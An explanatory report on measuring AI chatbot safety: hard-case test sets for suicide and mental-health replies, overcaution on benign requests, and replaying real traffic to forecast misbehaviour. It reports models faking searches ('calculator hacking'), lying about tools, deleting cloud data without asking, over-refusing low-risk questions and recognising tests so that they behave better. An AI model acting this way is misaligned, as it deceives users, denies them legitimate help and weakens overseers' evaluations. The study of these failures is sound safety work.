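A model could pass a set made up only of dangerous cases by treating every user as suicidal. Hard negatives, which are benign cases that resemble dangerous ones, reveal this overcaution. Anthropic pairs its risky requests with benign ones on the same subjects, such as questions about research on suicide prevention, and reports how often the model refuses the benign ones. Across 16 policy areas and seven languages, Claude Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests without extra instructions and to 99.53% with the instructions it receives on Anthropic's website. With those instructions, its refusal rate for benign requests rose from 0% to 0.34%. If 1% of the invented assistant's conversations were hard negatives (another invented figure), the assistant would turn away 340 users a day at a refusal rate of 0.34%.

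Without low-risk cases, evaluators can easily mistake caution for good judgment. Stamatis and colleagues asked Ash, a mental health app, and several general-purpose models 30 questions about suicide, which clinicians had sorted by risk. Ash never answered the high-risk questions directly, but it also answered the very low-risk ones directly only about 5% of the time. OpenAI's three GPT-5 models always gave direct answers to the very low-risk questions. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that Ash's reticence could reflect either sensible caution for a mental health app or indiscriminate avoidance.

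### OpenAI's disclosure of October 2025

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published prevalence estimates and results on enriched test sets for an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. The test sets contained more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. Clinicians separately rated more than 1,800 answers to compare the updated model with the older GPT-4o.

| | Severe mental health symptoms | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
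|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Acceptable answers on hard cases, August GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Acceptable answers on hard cases, October GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fall in undesired answers since GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Estimated fall in undesired answers in live traffic since August | 65% | 65% | 80% |

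The prevalence figures in the first column cover possible signs of psychosis or mania, while the test cases also include isolated delusions. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a separate set of long conversations picked for their high likelihood of failure. It called the prevalence figures its best current estimates and warned that they could change materially as its definitions and methods improved.

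The size of the improvement depends on the measure. On the hard mental health cases, unacceptable answers fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, while the estimated drop in live traffic was 65%. For emotional reliance, the drop was 94% on the hard cases and 80% in traffic. For suicide and self-harm, it was 61% on the hard cases and 65% in traffic. The clinicians' figures are lower than most of these, but they use a different baseline.

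These sets were hard by design, like the later tests for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, states that the company built the sets around cases its existing models did not yet handle ideally, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

### Why prevalence and the hard-case error rate cannot be multiplied

A reader of these figures might try to calculate how often ChatGPT mishandles a suicidal user. About 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and the October model failed on 9% of the hard cases. Multiplying the two gives 0.0045%, or about 1 message in 22,000.

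This number is not a valid failure rate. Multiplying the prevalence by the conditional failure rate works only if that rate is an average over the same situations the prevalence covers. Here the prevalence covers every message with signs of suicidal thoughts, including many that any recent model would handle well, while the 9% comes from conversations that OpenAI picked because they were difficult. The prevalence is also measured in messages, and the 9% in test conversations. Finally, an answer that falls short of OpenAI's detailed guidelines is not necessarily dangerous.

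Suppose that 5% of the invented assistant's crisis conversations are as hard as the cases in an enriched set. The model fails in 21% of these and in 1% of the others. Its conditional failure rate is then

0.05 × 21% + 0.95 × 1% = 2%

as in the running example. A developer who tested only the hard cases and multiplied 21% by the prevalence of crisis would predict 1,050 dangerous answers a day instead of 100. The error can also go the other way. A set of only the easier cases would predict 50.

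The calculation gives the right answer when the developer knows what share of real crises each group represents. An enriched set cannot provide those shares, because its makers chose the proportions. UCSF's teaching text *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* similarly notes that studies recruiting sick and healthy people separately provide no information about how likely a patient is to have the disease, before or after the test.

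### Cases chosen because an old model failed

A test set built from a model's past failures makes the next model look better than it is. Suppose that each of the invented assistant's 5,000 daily crisis conversations has an elicitation probability of 2%. The developer collects the day's 100 conversations with dangerous answers, removes those answers, and gives the conversations to a new model that is an exact copy of the old one. The copy will fail in about two of them. The failure rate seems to have fallen from 100% to 2% although the model is the same, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

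Running the old model again on the same cases removes this illusion, because both models are then scored on new responses. OpenAI did this with its August model to get the 27% and 50% in the table. A second bias remains. Suppose the old model always fails in one group of 100 conversations and the new model always fails in a different group of 100. They are equally dangerous, but the new model gets a perfect score on a set drawn from the old model's failures, because that set contains none of the conversations where the new model fails.

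This may account for part of the large gains in October 2025. Scores rose by 65 percentage points for mental health and 47 for emotional reliance, where OpenAI had just built new test sets around existing failures. In the addendum's two older self-harm categories, they rose by 6 and 8.5 points. But the update was also meant to improve behavior in the two new areas, so we cannot separate the two explanations from the scores alone. A fairer test set would take failures from several models, including the new one, or use cases chosen before anyone saw how either model answered.

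### Unknown dangers and saturated scores

An enriched test set contains only dangers that its makers have seen or imagined. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested a danger that most sets leave out. In 2,550 scripted conversations, a user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down suggestions of outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject. Every chatbot recommended help at first, so a test that ended there would have scored them alike. The number of refusals before they stopped recommending help varied widely, and newer versions stopped sooner. Clinicians may disagree about how often a chatbot should repeat the offer, but detecting this change in behavior requires such a test.

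Developers can also leave the same gap in a model's training and its test. OpenAI uses the same detailed guides to teach its models and to track their performance, so if a guide omits a danger, neither the training nor the test will cover it. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may behave better than they would with a real user.

As models improve, their scores approach 100% and stop distinguishing between them. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 27% on the harder mental health cases that OpenAI introduced that year. In December, OpenAI reported 99.5% for GPT-5.2 Instant. If the set still had about 1,000 conversations, GPT-5.2 Instant failed only about five, too few to distinguish it reliably from a model that fails half as often.

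Models can saturate one part of a test set and not another. The median model in *DistressBench* met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content but only 46.0% of those for calming the situation. A high score may also mean that a developer has trained its model on the test. To detect this, Rein and colleagues published half of the 718 conversations and kept the rest private.

### Clear cases and healthy controls

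The choice of cases also affects how well a grader or monitor appears to work. In medicine, a quick way to evaluate a new test is to try it on patients known to have the disease and a separate group of healthy people. Holtman and colleagues explain why this overstates the test's accuracy. Advanced disease is easier to detect, so sensitivity comes out too high. Healthy volunteers also lack the other illnesses that might cause false alarms, so the false-positive rate comes out too low. Epidemiologists call this spectrum bias, because the study leaves out the middle of the spectrum between obviously sick and obviously well.

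Researchers often measure the effect with the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and the false-positive rate in one number:

[sensitivity/(1 − sensitivity)] ÷ [false-positive rate/(1 − false-positive rate)]

A higher ratio means a more accurate test. Holtman and colleagues report that studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately may overstate the ratio by a factor of five on average. Among 487 studies of medical tests published in 31 reviews, those that compared severe cases with healthy people had ratios 4.9 times as high as the others, but this estimate is uncertain. Only five studies had this design, and the 95% confidence interval was 0.6 to 37.3. An earlier analysis of 218 test evaluations gives a more precise estimate, finding that those with a separate control group overstated the ratio threefold, with an interval of 2.0 to 4.5.

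Suppose the developer of the invented assistant tested its monitor on clear crises and ordinary small talk, and found a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The diagnostic odds ratio would be 9 ÷ (0.01/0.99) = 891. If this were three times too high, the true ratio would be 297. At the same sensitivity, the false-positive rate would then be about 2.9%, and the monitor would wrongly flag about 294,000 conversations a day instead of 100,000.

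Filling the set with hard negatives can cause the opposite error. Holtman and colleagues point out that a study overstates a test's false-positive rate for routine care when its control patients have a different illness that also triggers the test. Suppose the monitor flags 20% of hard negatives, which make up 1% of the assistant's traffic. Those hard negatives produce 20,000 false alarms a day, but a developer who applied the 20% rate to all harmless conversations would expect 2 million. It is better to test the monitor on both ordinary conversations and hard negatives and report the two rates separately.

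### Severe dangers and fixed comparisons

Despite these biases, an enriched set can still show that a severe danger exists. OpenAI notes that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a sample of a million, so developers still need targeted tests for such cases. The invented assistant would fail this way about once a day. A developer who suspects the danger can write 100 versions of the situation. If the model fails in 30 of them, the developer has good reason to fix it before release, even without knowing how common the situation is. Holtman and colleagues give a similar role to medical studies that compare patients who clearly have a disease with healthy controls. Such studies cannot show how a test will perform in practice, but a test that does badly even there may not be worth studying further.

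An enriched set is also an efficient way to compare two models, provided that neither model's failures guided the choice of cases. Suppose the old model fails in 40 of 1,000 cases, the new one fails in 20, and both fail in 12. McNemar's test uses only the 36 cases in which one model fails and the other succeeds, because the rest don't help show which is better. The new model does better in 28 of the 36. If the two were equally good, each would be equally likely to do better in any of these cases, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.1% of the time.

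Small differences are still hard to detect. Rein and colleagues ranked their 25 models and compared each with the next in a similar paired test, but could reliably separate only 11 of the 24 pairs. The scoring method can also favor one model. Their top model wrote the longest answers, which had more chances to meet the criteria, and a simple adjustment for length moved it from first place to seventh.

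The cases and the grader also have to stay the same. The October disclosure gave the August GPT-5 a score of about 51% for emotional reliance. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave the same model 68.8%. OpenAI had warned that its new tests might evolve, but a developer who compared the two scores could mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

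Even a careful comparison on hard cases can rank two models differently than live traffic does. On OpenAI's hard cases for emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 78.5%, slightly worse than its predecessor's 81.2%. But when OpenAI gave each model to some of its users, the new one produced fewer undesired answers, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in that result. OpenAI describes its hard cases as close to a worst case, and most are very long conversations in which an earlier model has already behaved badly.

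Both results can be correct. Suppose a new version of the invented assistant's model fails in 25% of hard crisis conversations instead of 21%, but in 0.5% of the others instead of 1%. It does worse on the enriched set, but because hard cases are only 5% of crises, its conditional failure rate falls from 2% to about 1.7%, and it gives about 86 dangerous answers a day instead of 100.

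## Replaying ordinary traffic through a new model

A developer cannot sample a new model's traffic before releasing it. In replay, the new model instead answers in conversations people have already had with the old one.

### The five steps

OpenAI calls its version of replay deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues divide it into five steps:

1. The developer draws user messages uniformly at random from recent traffic. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and discards the rest. A conversation with 40 user messages is therefore four times as likely to appear as one with ten.
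2. The new model writes the next answer, under conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. An automated audit searches these answers for kinds of misbehavior that are not yet on the developer's list.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to the list, fixes the grading instructions for each kind, and grades every answer. The share of answers that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, the developer applies the same graders to the new model's real traffic and compares the result with the forecast.

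The last two steps have to use the same graders, because a stricter grader after release would make an accurate forecast look too low. But both steps then share the graders' mistakes, so if the graders wrongly flag many harmless answers, replay may predict the number of flags very well and still give the wrong failure rate.

In a replay, the new model writes only one answer per conversation, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones, so replay cannot show a new model leading a user astray over 20 of its own messages. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, so they kept the simpler method.

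The third step can find failures that never occurred in the original traffic. In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. OpenAI called this behavior "calculator hacking". Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on replayed conversations and concluded that it would have found the behavior before release.

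An audit can also give a rough idea of how much it has missed. The Good–Turing estimator, a method from statistics, puts the share of future answers that contain an unseen type of failure at

number of types seen exactly once ÷ number of answers examined

Suppose the developer of the invented assistant audits 200,000 replayed answers and finds three types of failure that occur once each. The Good–Turing estimate is 3 in 200,000, so about 1,500 of the assistant's 100 million messages a day would contain a type of failure that the audit had not seen. The estimate depends on what counts as a separate type. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), which uses Good–Turing as a baseline for its own method, puts two incidents in the same type if the same concrete fix could detect or prevent both.

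### OpenAI's test on the GPT-5 series

Williams and colleagues tested replay on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from the "Thinking" versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason at length before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven were disallowed content, such as unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the other nine were forms of deception or evasion, such as inventing the result of a search.

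The researchers made 60 forecasts, one for each of 20 categories in each of the last three releases. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The researchers fixed their final forecasts for GPT-5.4 before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes, but after the model's release, because they had improved the replay system in the meantime.

They compared replay with the hard prompts that OpenAI reports in its system cards, which are real conversations where earlier models misbehaved and were available for nine categories of disallowed content. In 13 cases, the real rate in one of these categories rose or fell at least 1.5-fold from one release to the next. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the hard prompts did so in seven (54%). In all five cases where only one method was right, it was replay. If the two methods were equally good, a split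 this uneven would occur about 6% of the time.

Extremism shows how a hard test set can miss a change completely. The replay and real rates here are per 100,000 model messages:

| Releases compared | Failures on hard prompts | Rate in replay | Real rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 0% → 0% | 0.7 → 1.3 | 0.1 → 2.0 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 0% → 0% | 1.9 → 1.3 | 2.0 → 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0% → 0% | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 4.6 |

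Every model passed all the hard prompts, so the prompts showed no change while the real rate rose, fell and rose again. Replay correctly predicted the direction of all three changes but was much less accurate about their size. It estimated a rate of 1.3 for each new model, and GPT-5.4's real rate was about 3.5 times that. Some of these numbers also rest on very few cases. The researchers had roughly 200,000 conversations for each of the earlier releases, so a rate of 2 in 100,000 means about four failures.

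Extremism accounts for three of the six cases that the hard prompts got wrong. Without it, replay scores nine out of ten and the hard prompts score seven out of ten, a much smaller advantage than 92% against 54%.

Replay also forecasts the rate itself. To measure the error, Williams and colleagues divided the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller, so forecasts of half and twice the real rate both count as twofold errors. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a forecast with the median error was about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

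The forecast and real rates were also strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But some failures are far more common than others in every release, so any method that puts the categories in roughly the right order will produce a high correlation, including one that predicts no change in the rates. Under GPT-5.4, for example, disallowed sexual content was about 30 times as common as unsafe help with self-harm.

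### Where the forecasts failed

Williams and colleagues had predicted that replay would beat exactly that assumption. They scored each forecast rate *p* against the number of failures *K* that they later found in *N* real answers:

score = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] ÷ *N*

A lower score means that the forecast made the real count less surprising. For GPT-5.4, replay scored better than the "no change" forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The study therefore does not support the prediction. These are some of the results, again per 100,000 messages:

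| Category | Replay forecast | "No change" forecast | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |

Replay was most accurate on lying about tools, where it predicted a threefold rise almost exactly. Its largest error was on calculator hacking, which turned out to be 21 times as common as forecast. Compared with GPT-5.2's real rate, the forecast implied that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but it more than tripled. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

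"No change" was a better forecast than replay in the three categories closest to the running example (emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm). The differences were small for mental health and self-harm, but replay missed a large rise in emotional reliance.

The average score is weak evidence of how well replay works for such categories, because common failures dominate it. Fabricated facts changed the total over 700 times as much as self-harm did. A replay system could misjudge self-harm badly and still do well on this test, just as a model can score well on average despite some very bad answers.

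Williams and colleagues found that replay had a smaller error than a forecast of "no change" in eight of the 11 categories whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, and in three of the other nine. The result for the 11 categories is useful because large changes matter most when deciding whether to release a model. But nobody knows beforehand which categories will change, and a "no change" forecast is bound to do badly on categories chosen because they changed.

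The comparison with hard prompts is also weaker than it first appears. The researchers revised their analysis twice, and the *p*-values (the chance of an advantage at least this large if there were no real difference) moved a good deal:

| Version of the analysis | Replay against "no change" | Replay against hard prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Forecasts made before release, March 6 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, outcomes still unseen, April 20 | 0.20 | 0.006 |
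| After correcting two errors, outcomes known | 0.66 | 0.047 |

One error had made the hard prompts look worse than they were. The other, a miscopied rate for fabricated facts, had favored replay over "no change". The researchers made these corrections after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the final p-value of 0.047 as confirming their prediction, even though it is below the usual 0.05 threshold.

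The hard prompts were also at a disadvantage because they measure a failure rate on difficult cases, which the researchers had to convert into a rate for ordinary traffic. For each category, they fitted a line with two adjustable numbers to the results of just three earlier models. GPT-5.4 passed every hard prompt for nonviolent wrongdoing, and the line gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4. This is good evidence against using hard prompts to forecast rates, but the comparison did not test how well they find severe failures.

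### An unfaithful copy and changed traffic

A replay forecast can be wrong because the replayed conversations differ from the ones the new model will have, or because the replay system does not reproduce the live product. After release, a developer can separate the two by also replaying the new model on its own traffic. For GPT-5.4, the split is

forecast ÷ real rate = (forecast ÷ self-replay rate) × (self-replay rate ÷ real rate)

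The first factor isolates the change in traffic by comparing the same model in the same replay system on old and new traffic. The second compares replay with reality on the same traffic, so it measures how closely the replay matches reality.

Suppose the invented assistant's new model gives 100 dangerous answers a day in real use. Replaying its own traffic through it gives a rate equivalent to 40 a day, and replaying the old model's traffic gives 50. Inaccuracies in the replay lower the estimate 2.5-fold and the difference in traffic raises it 1.25-fold, so the forecast is half the true rate. The two errors partly cancel here. Because such errors can offset each other, a good forecast does not prove that the replay was accurate or that the two models' traffic was similar.

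In OpenAI's study, the largest errors came mainly from the replay's imperfect copy of the live product. With a perfect copy, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the replayed answers with different software from the live product's, which they have since corrected. Engineers can fix this kind of problem, but they can't predict with certainty what users will ask next month.

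However, traffic changes even when the model stays the same. In the typical category, the failure rate varied more within one model's time in use than between one model and the next. OpenAI was also adjusting the models' standing instructions during these periods, so users may not have caused all of the variation. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, although they used longer periods themselves.

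Before releasing a new model, a developer can check the accuracy of replaying by running the old model on its own traffic, where the real rate of bad behavior is already known. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports this check for GPT-5.5, with a median error of 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behavior such as deception. To forecast how the rates would change, OpenAI then compared a replay of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, with a replay of GPT-5.5. If replaying halves both models' measured rates, the ratio between them is still correct.

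OpenAI used this comparison to predict about 40% more disallowed sexual content, about 40% fewer bad answers on mental health, and no other significant change in disallowed content. It used a lenient threshold (*p* < 0.1) and did not correct for testing many categories, so up to one in ten unchanged categories could appear to have changed by chance.

Comparing replays of two models does not help if the replay system distorts their results differently. OpenAI raised this possibility in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which called the method "still experimental". It suspected that removing personal details from the conversations was causing false alarms about fabricated facts, and that the effect might differ between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4.

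Changes to the system can also make old forecasts impossible to check. In April 2026, OpenAI estimated that 56 in 100,000 of GPT-5.5's messages would violate its harassment policy. In July, it estimated 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet found no significant difference in harassment between the two models when it replayed traffic through both. Most of the apparent improvement must therefore have come from changes in the measurement. OpenAI said its system had changed too much for a fair test of the GPT-5.5 forecasts, which left GPT-5.4 as the only release with a published blind test.

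### Replaying agents that use tools

Replay is harder when the model acts as an agent, carrying out a task by running commands, editing files or searching the web. One coding task can involve hundreds of steps, and the result of each depends on the state of the outside world at that moment, which the developer can rarely recreate exactly. The developer also cannot run an untested model on live systems, because it might delete the data that the test is meant to protect.

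OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to GPT-5.4, using GPT-5.5 as the new model. They gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. The simulator can return the recorded result when the new model runs the same command as the old one, and it can often run other commands on the copied code.

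To check realism, the researchers showed another model a real continuation and a simulated one, and asked it to pick the real one. Without the four aids, it chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This shows only that one judge could not tell them apart. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, it chose the simulated version 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra, so some detectable differences remained.

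The results have still been useful for comparing models. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without asking. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI had also predicted from an earlier replay that Sol would seriously misbehave more often than GPT-5.5, and it saw increases of similar size when it monitored Sol's real use inside the company.

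### Whether models recognize the test

Replay should also reduce evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, because the model sees a conversation that a real person wrote.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. OpenAI reports 5.1% for replayed conversations. For six groups of conventional tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. The model mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". In the real conversations it mistook for tests, users were often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

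A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it. Such thoughts appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62–76% of conventional tests for misaligned behavior. Replayed traffic was within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic on all the measures they used.

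These comparisons favor replay over tests written from scratch. The six groups covered scheming, cheating, coding and difficult questions with checkable answers, and none contained real crisis conversations. An enriched test set built from real conversations might be just as hard for a model to recognize as replay is. OpenAI notes that many of its own tests avoid the recognition problem because they come from real traffic.

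Newer models may also be more likely to suspect a test. In the replay of internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from a mixture of models, so Astra might raise the possibility more often in real use too. When OpenAI left out every task where either model had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But the same system card reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than earlier models had, so when it doesn't mention a test, that is weaker evidence that it didn't suspect one.

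### Private conversations and public substitutes

Developers cannot replay all of their traffic. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and it automatically removed identifying details. It left out Temporary Chats, business accounts, its own employees' chats and traffic from other companies' products. It also left out conversations with attached files because its system could not process them. Strictly speaking, the forecasts apply only to the conversations that remain.

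This could matter a great deal for suicide risk, because people may be more careful about privacy when they discuss it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the developer can't replay half of the invented assistant's crisis conversations and 20% of all others. Crisis conversations would then be about 1 in 3,200 of those the developer can replay, instead of 1 in 2,000. The forecast number of dangerous answers would be more than a third too low, even if the replay were otherwise perfect.

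Outside researchers usually cannot see private traffic. One substitute is WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by giving people free access in exchange for permission to collect their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of three GPT-5 models. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for OpenAI's recent private traffic. Predictions from WildChat were also right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better in a category, compared with 50% for guessing.

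That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. In a larger comparison with five models, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outsider could use such a forecast to tell a common failure from a rare one, but not to show that a model meets a strict safety target.

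Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats. About two-thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll also note that people who volunteer their chats may avoid sensitive subjects. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behavior only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold.

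Researchers can use public conversations to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two sets of scores ranked those models almost identically. Ordinary chats may therefore reveal something about behavior in extreme situations, but Sheahan and Carroll more cautiously suggest that common faults, such as excessive compliance, drive both rankings. If so, the agreement is weak evidence about rare catastrophic failures.

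### The floor

OpenAI's floor of about 1 in 200,000 messages roughly corresponds to the size of its smaller samples, since a failure at that rate would appear once, on average, in 200,000 replayed answers.

In the invented assistant, a failure at the floor would occur 500 times a day. The dangerous crisis answers, at 1 in 1,000,000 messages, are five times rarer. A replay of 200,000 messages would contain 0.2 dangerous answers on average and would have an 82% chance of containing none. Even 700,000 would contain none about half the time. (Someone who read 700,000 whole conversations would find seven on average, but replay produces only one of the ten answers in each.)

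A replay of 200,000 messages could miss even a tenfold increase in dangerous answers. If the number rose from 100 a day to 1,000, the replay would contain none about 14% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, from 100 a day to 200, the developer would have to replay roughly 23 million messages through each model.

The floor matters less for broader categories. Unsafe help with self-harm, as OpenAI's grader defined it, occurred in 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 messages, 37 times the rate of the invented failure. But forecasts from smaller samples were still erratic. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the replay rate for self-harm fell from 7.3 to 1.3 per 100,000, while the real rate fell only from 5.5 to 5.0.

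Replaying more traffic would help detect rarer failures, but it would not reveal a danger that arises only when people use the new model in ways the old one did not allow. For rare dangers that do appear in old traffic, Williams and colleagues suggest using weighted sampling in future versions of replay.

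## Oversampling suspicious conversations and weighting the result back

In weighted sampling, the developer grades more of the suspicious conversations and then corrects for having chosen them more often. The method is an old one in survey research. Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling*, a course text, gives the example of counting the job openings in a city. Large firms have most of the openings, so a researcher learns more by visiting them more often than small ones. A simple average of those visits would be too high, so the researcher then gives each large firm less weight.

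### A score that chooses the sample but not the verdict

The method needs a screen and a grader. The screen gives every conversation a risk score, so it must use little enough compute to run on all traffic. The grader judges only the conversations in the sample. The score affects only a conversation's chance of being selected, and the grader's judgment of the answer determines whether a sampled conversation counts as a failure.

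Keeping flags separate from the failure count makes results comparable over time. If a developer counted every flagged conversation as a failure, lowering the flagging threshold would raise the apparent failure rate even though the model had not changed.

The monitor in the running example can serve as a simple screen. With its 90% sensitivity and 1% false-positive rate, it flags 104,450 of a day's conversations and leaves 9,895,550 unflagged. If the model failed at the same rate in flagged and unflagged crises, 90 of the day's 100 failures would be flagged. But both the screen and the model could easily miss a user who hints at suicide without mentioning it. Suppose, then, that only 60 of the failures are flagged and 40 are not (these numbers are invented, like the rest of the example). The model then fails in 1.3% of the crises that the screen catches and in 8% of the 500 that it misses.

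### Weighting each failure by its chance of selection

Suppose the developer has the budget to grade 40,000 conversations and draws 20,000 at random from each group. A flagged conversation has a 19% chance of selection, so each one in the sample stands for about 5.2 flagged conversations. An unflagged conversation has a 0.2% chance and stands for about 495. Strief and Meeden, in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*, likewise describe a weight as the number of population units that one sampled unit represents.

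To estimate the day's failures, the developer adds up the weights of the failures in the sample:

estimated failures = Σ *yᵢ*/*πᵢ*

Here *yᵢ* is 1 if conversation *i* contains a failure and 0 if it doesn't, *πᵢ* is the conversation's chance of being in the sample, and the sum runs over the sample. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator is a close relative for samples in which the same conversation can come up more than once:

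estimated failures = (1/*n*) × Σ *yᵢ*/*pᵢ*

Here *n* is the number of draws and *pᵢ* is the chance of picking conversation *i* on each draw. When the sample is a small part of the traffic, *πᵢ* is close to *n* × *pᵢ*, so the two formulas give almost the same answer.

Both estimators are unbiased, which means that their average over many samples equals the true number. A dangerous conversation with selection probability *π* adds 1/*π* to the estimate when it is in the sample and nothing when it isn't. On average it adds

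*π* × 1/*π* = 1

so every failure counts exactly once on average, however likely or unlikely its selection was. Any single estimate can still be far off. Penn State's text works through every possible sample of two from three farms that together produce 42 units of wheat. The Horvitz–Thompson estimates run from about 17 to 55, but their average, weighted by how likely each sample is, is exactly 42.

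The proof fails if a conversation has no chance of selection, because no weight can make up for its absence from every sample. A developer who graded only flagged conversations would get an estimate of 60 on average, no matter how many labels they paid for, and could not detect the other 40 from the results.

This can also happen by accident. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) describes a video platform whose reviewers start with the highest-scoring videos to remove bad content quickly, so the unreviewed videos tend to have low scores. Suppose the assistant's graders finish all 20,000 flagged conversations but only 10,000 of the unflagged ones. If the developer still gives each unflagged failure a weight of 495, that group will contribute 20 failures on average instead of 40. Dividing by the number graded raises the weight to 990 and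 removes the bias, as long as the graders' choice of which conversations to skip was unrelated to how dangerous the answers were.

### How Pinterest measures harmful posts

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has used weighted sampling every day for more than a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, define prevalence as the share of a day's views that went to posts violating a given policy. Each post gets a sampling weight

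*w* = *C*^ν × (*s*^γ + ε)

where *C* is the number of views and *s* is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The exponents ν and γ set how strongly views and risk affect selection. Pinterest uses 1 for both, so doubling a post's views doubles its chance on each draw, and doubling its score very nearly does. The small positive number ε keeps that chance above zero even for a post with a score of almost nothing. Posts with no score get a substitute, such as the day's median.

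A language model labels the sampled posts. The system then divides the weighted views of violating posts by the weighted views of all sampled posts. It also records where each post's views came from, so Pinterest can use one sample to compare countries or parts of the app.

Over a year of daily runs, adding the risk score raised the share of violating posts in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with using the same number of labels on posts selected by views alone. Dobi and colleagues measured precision separately, by simulating 300,000 posts, 0.5% of them violating, and drawing 10,000 labels at a time. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the violating share of the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the 95% confidence interval about 46% narrower. Without the score, Pinterest would need about 3.4 times as many labels to get an interval that narrow.

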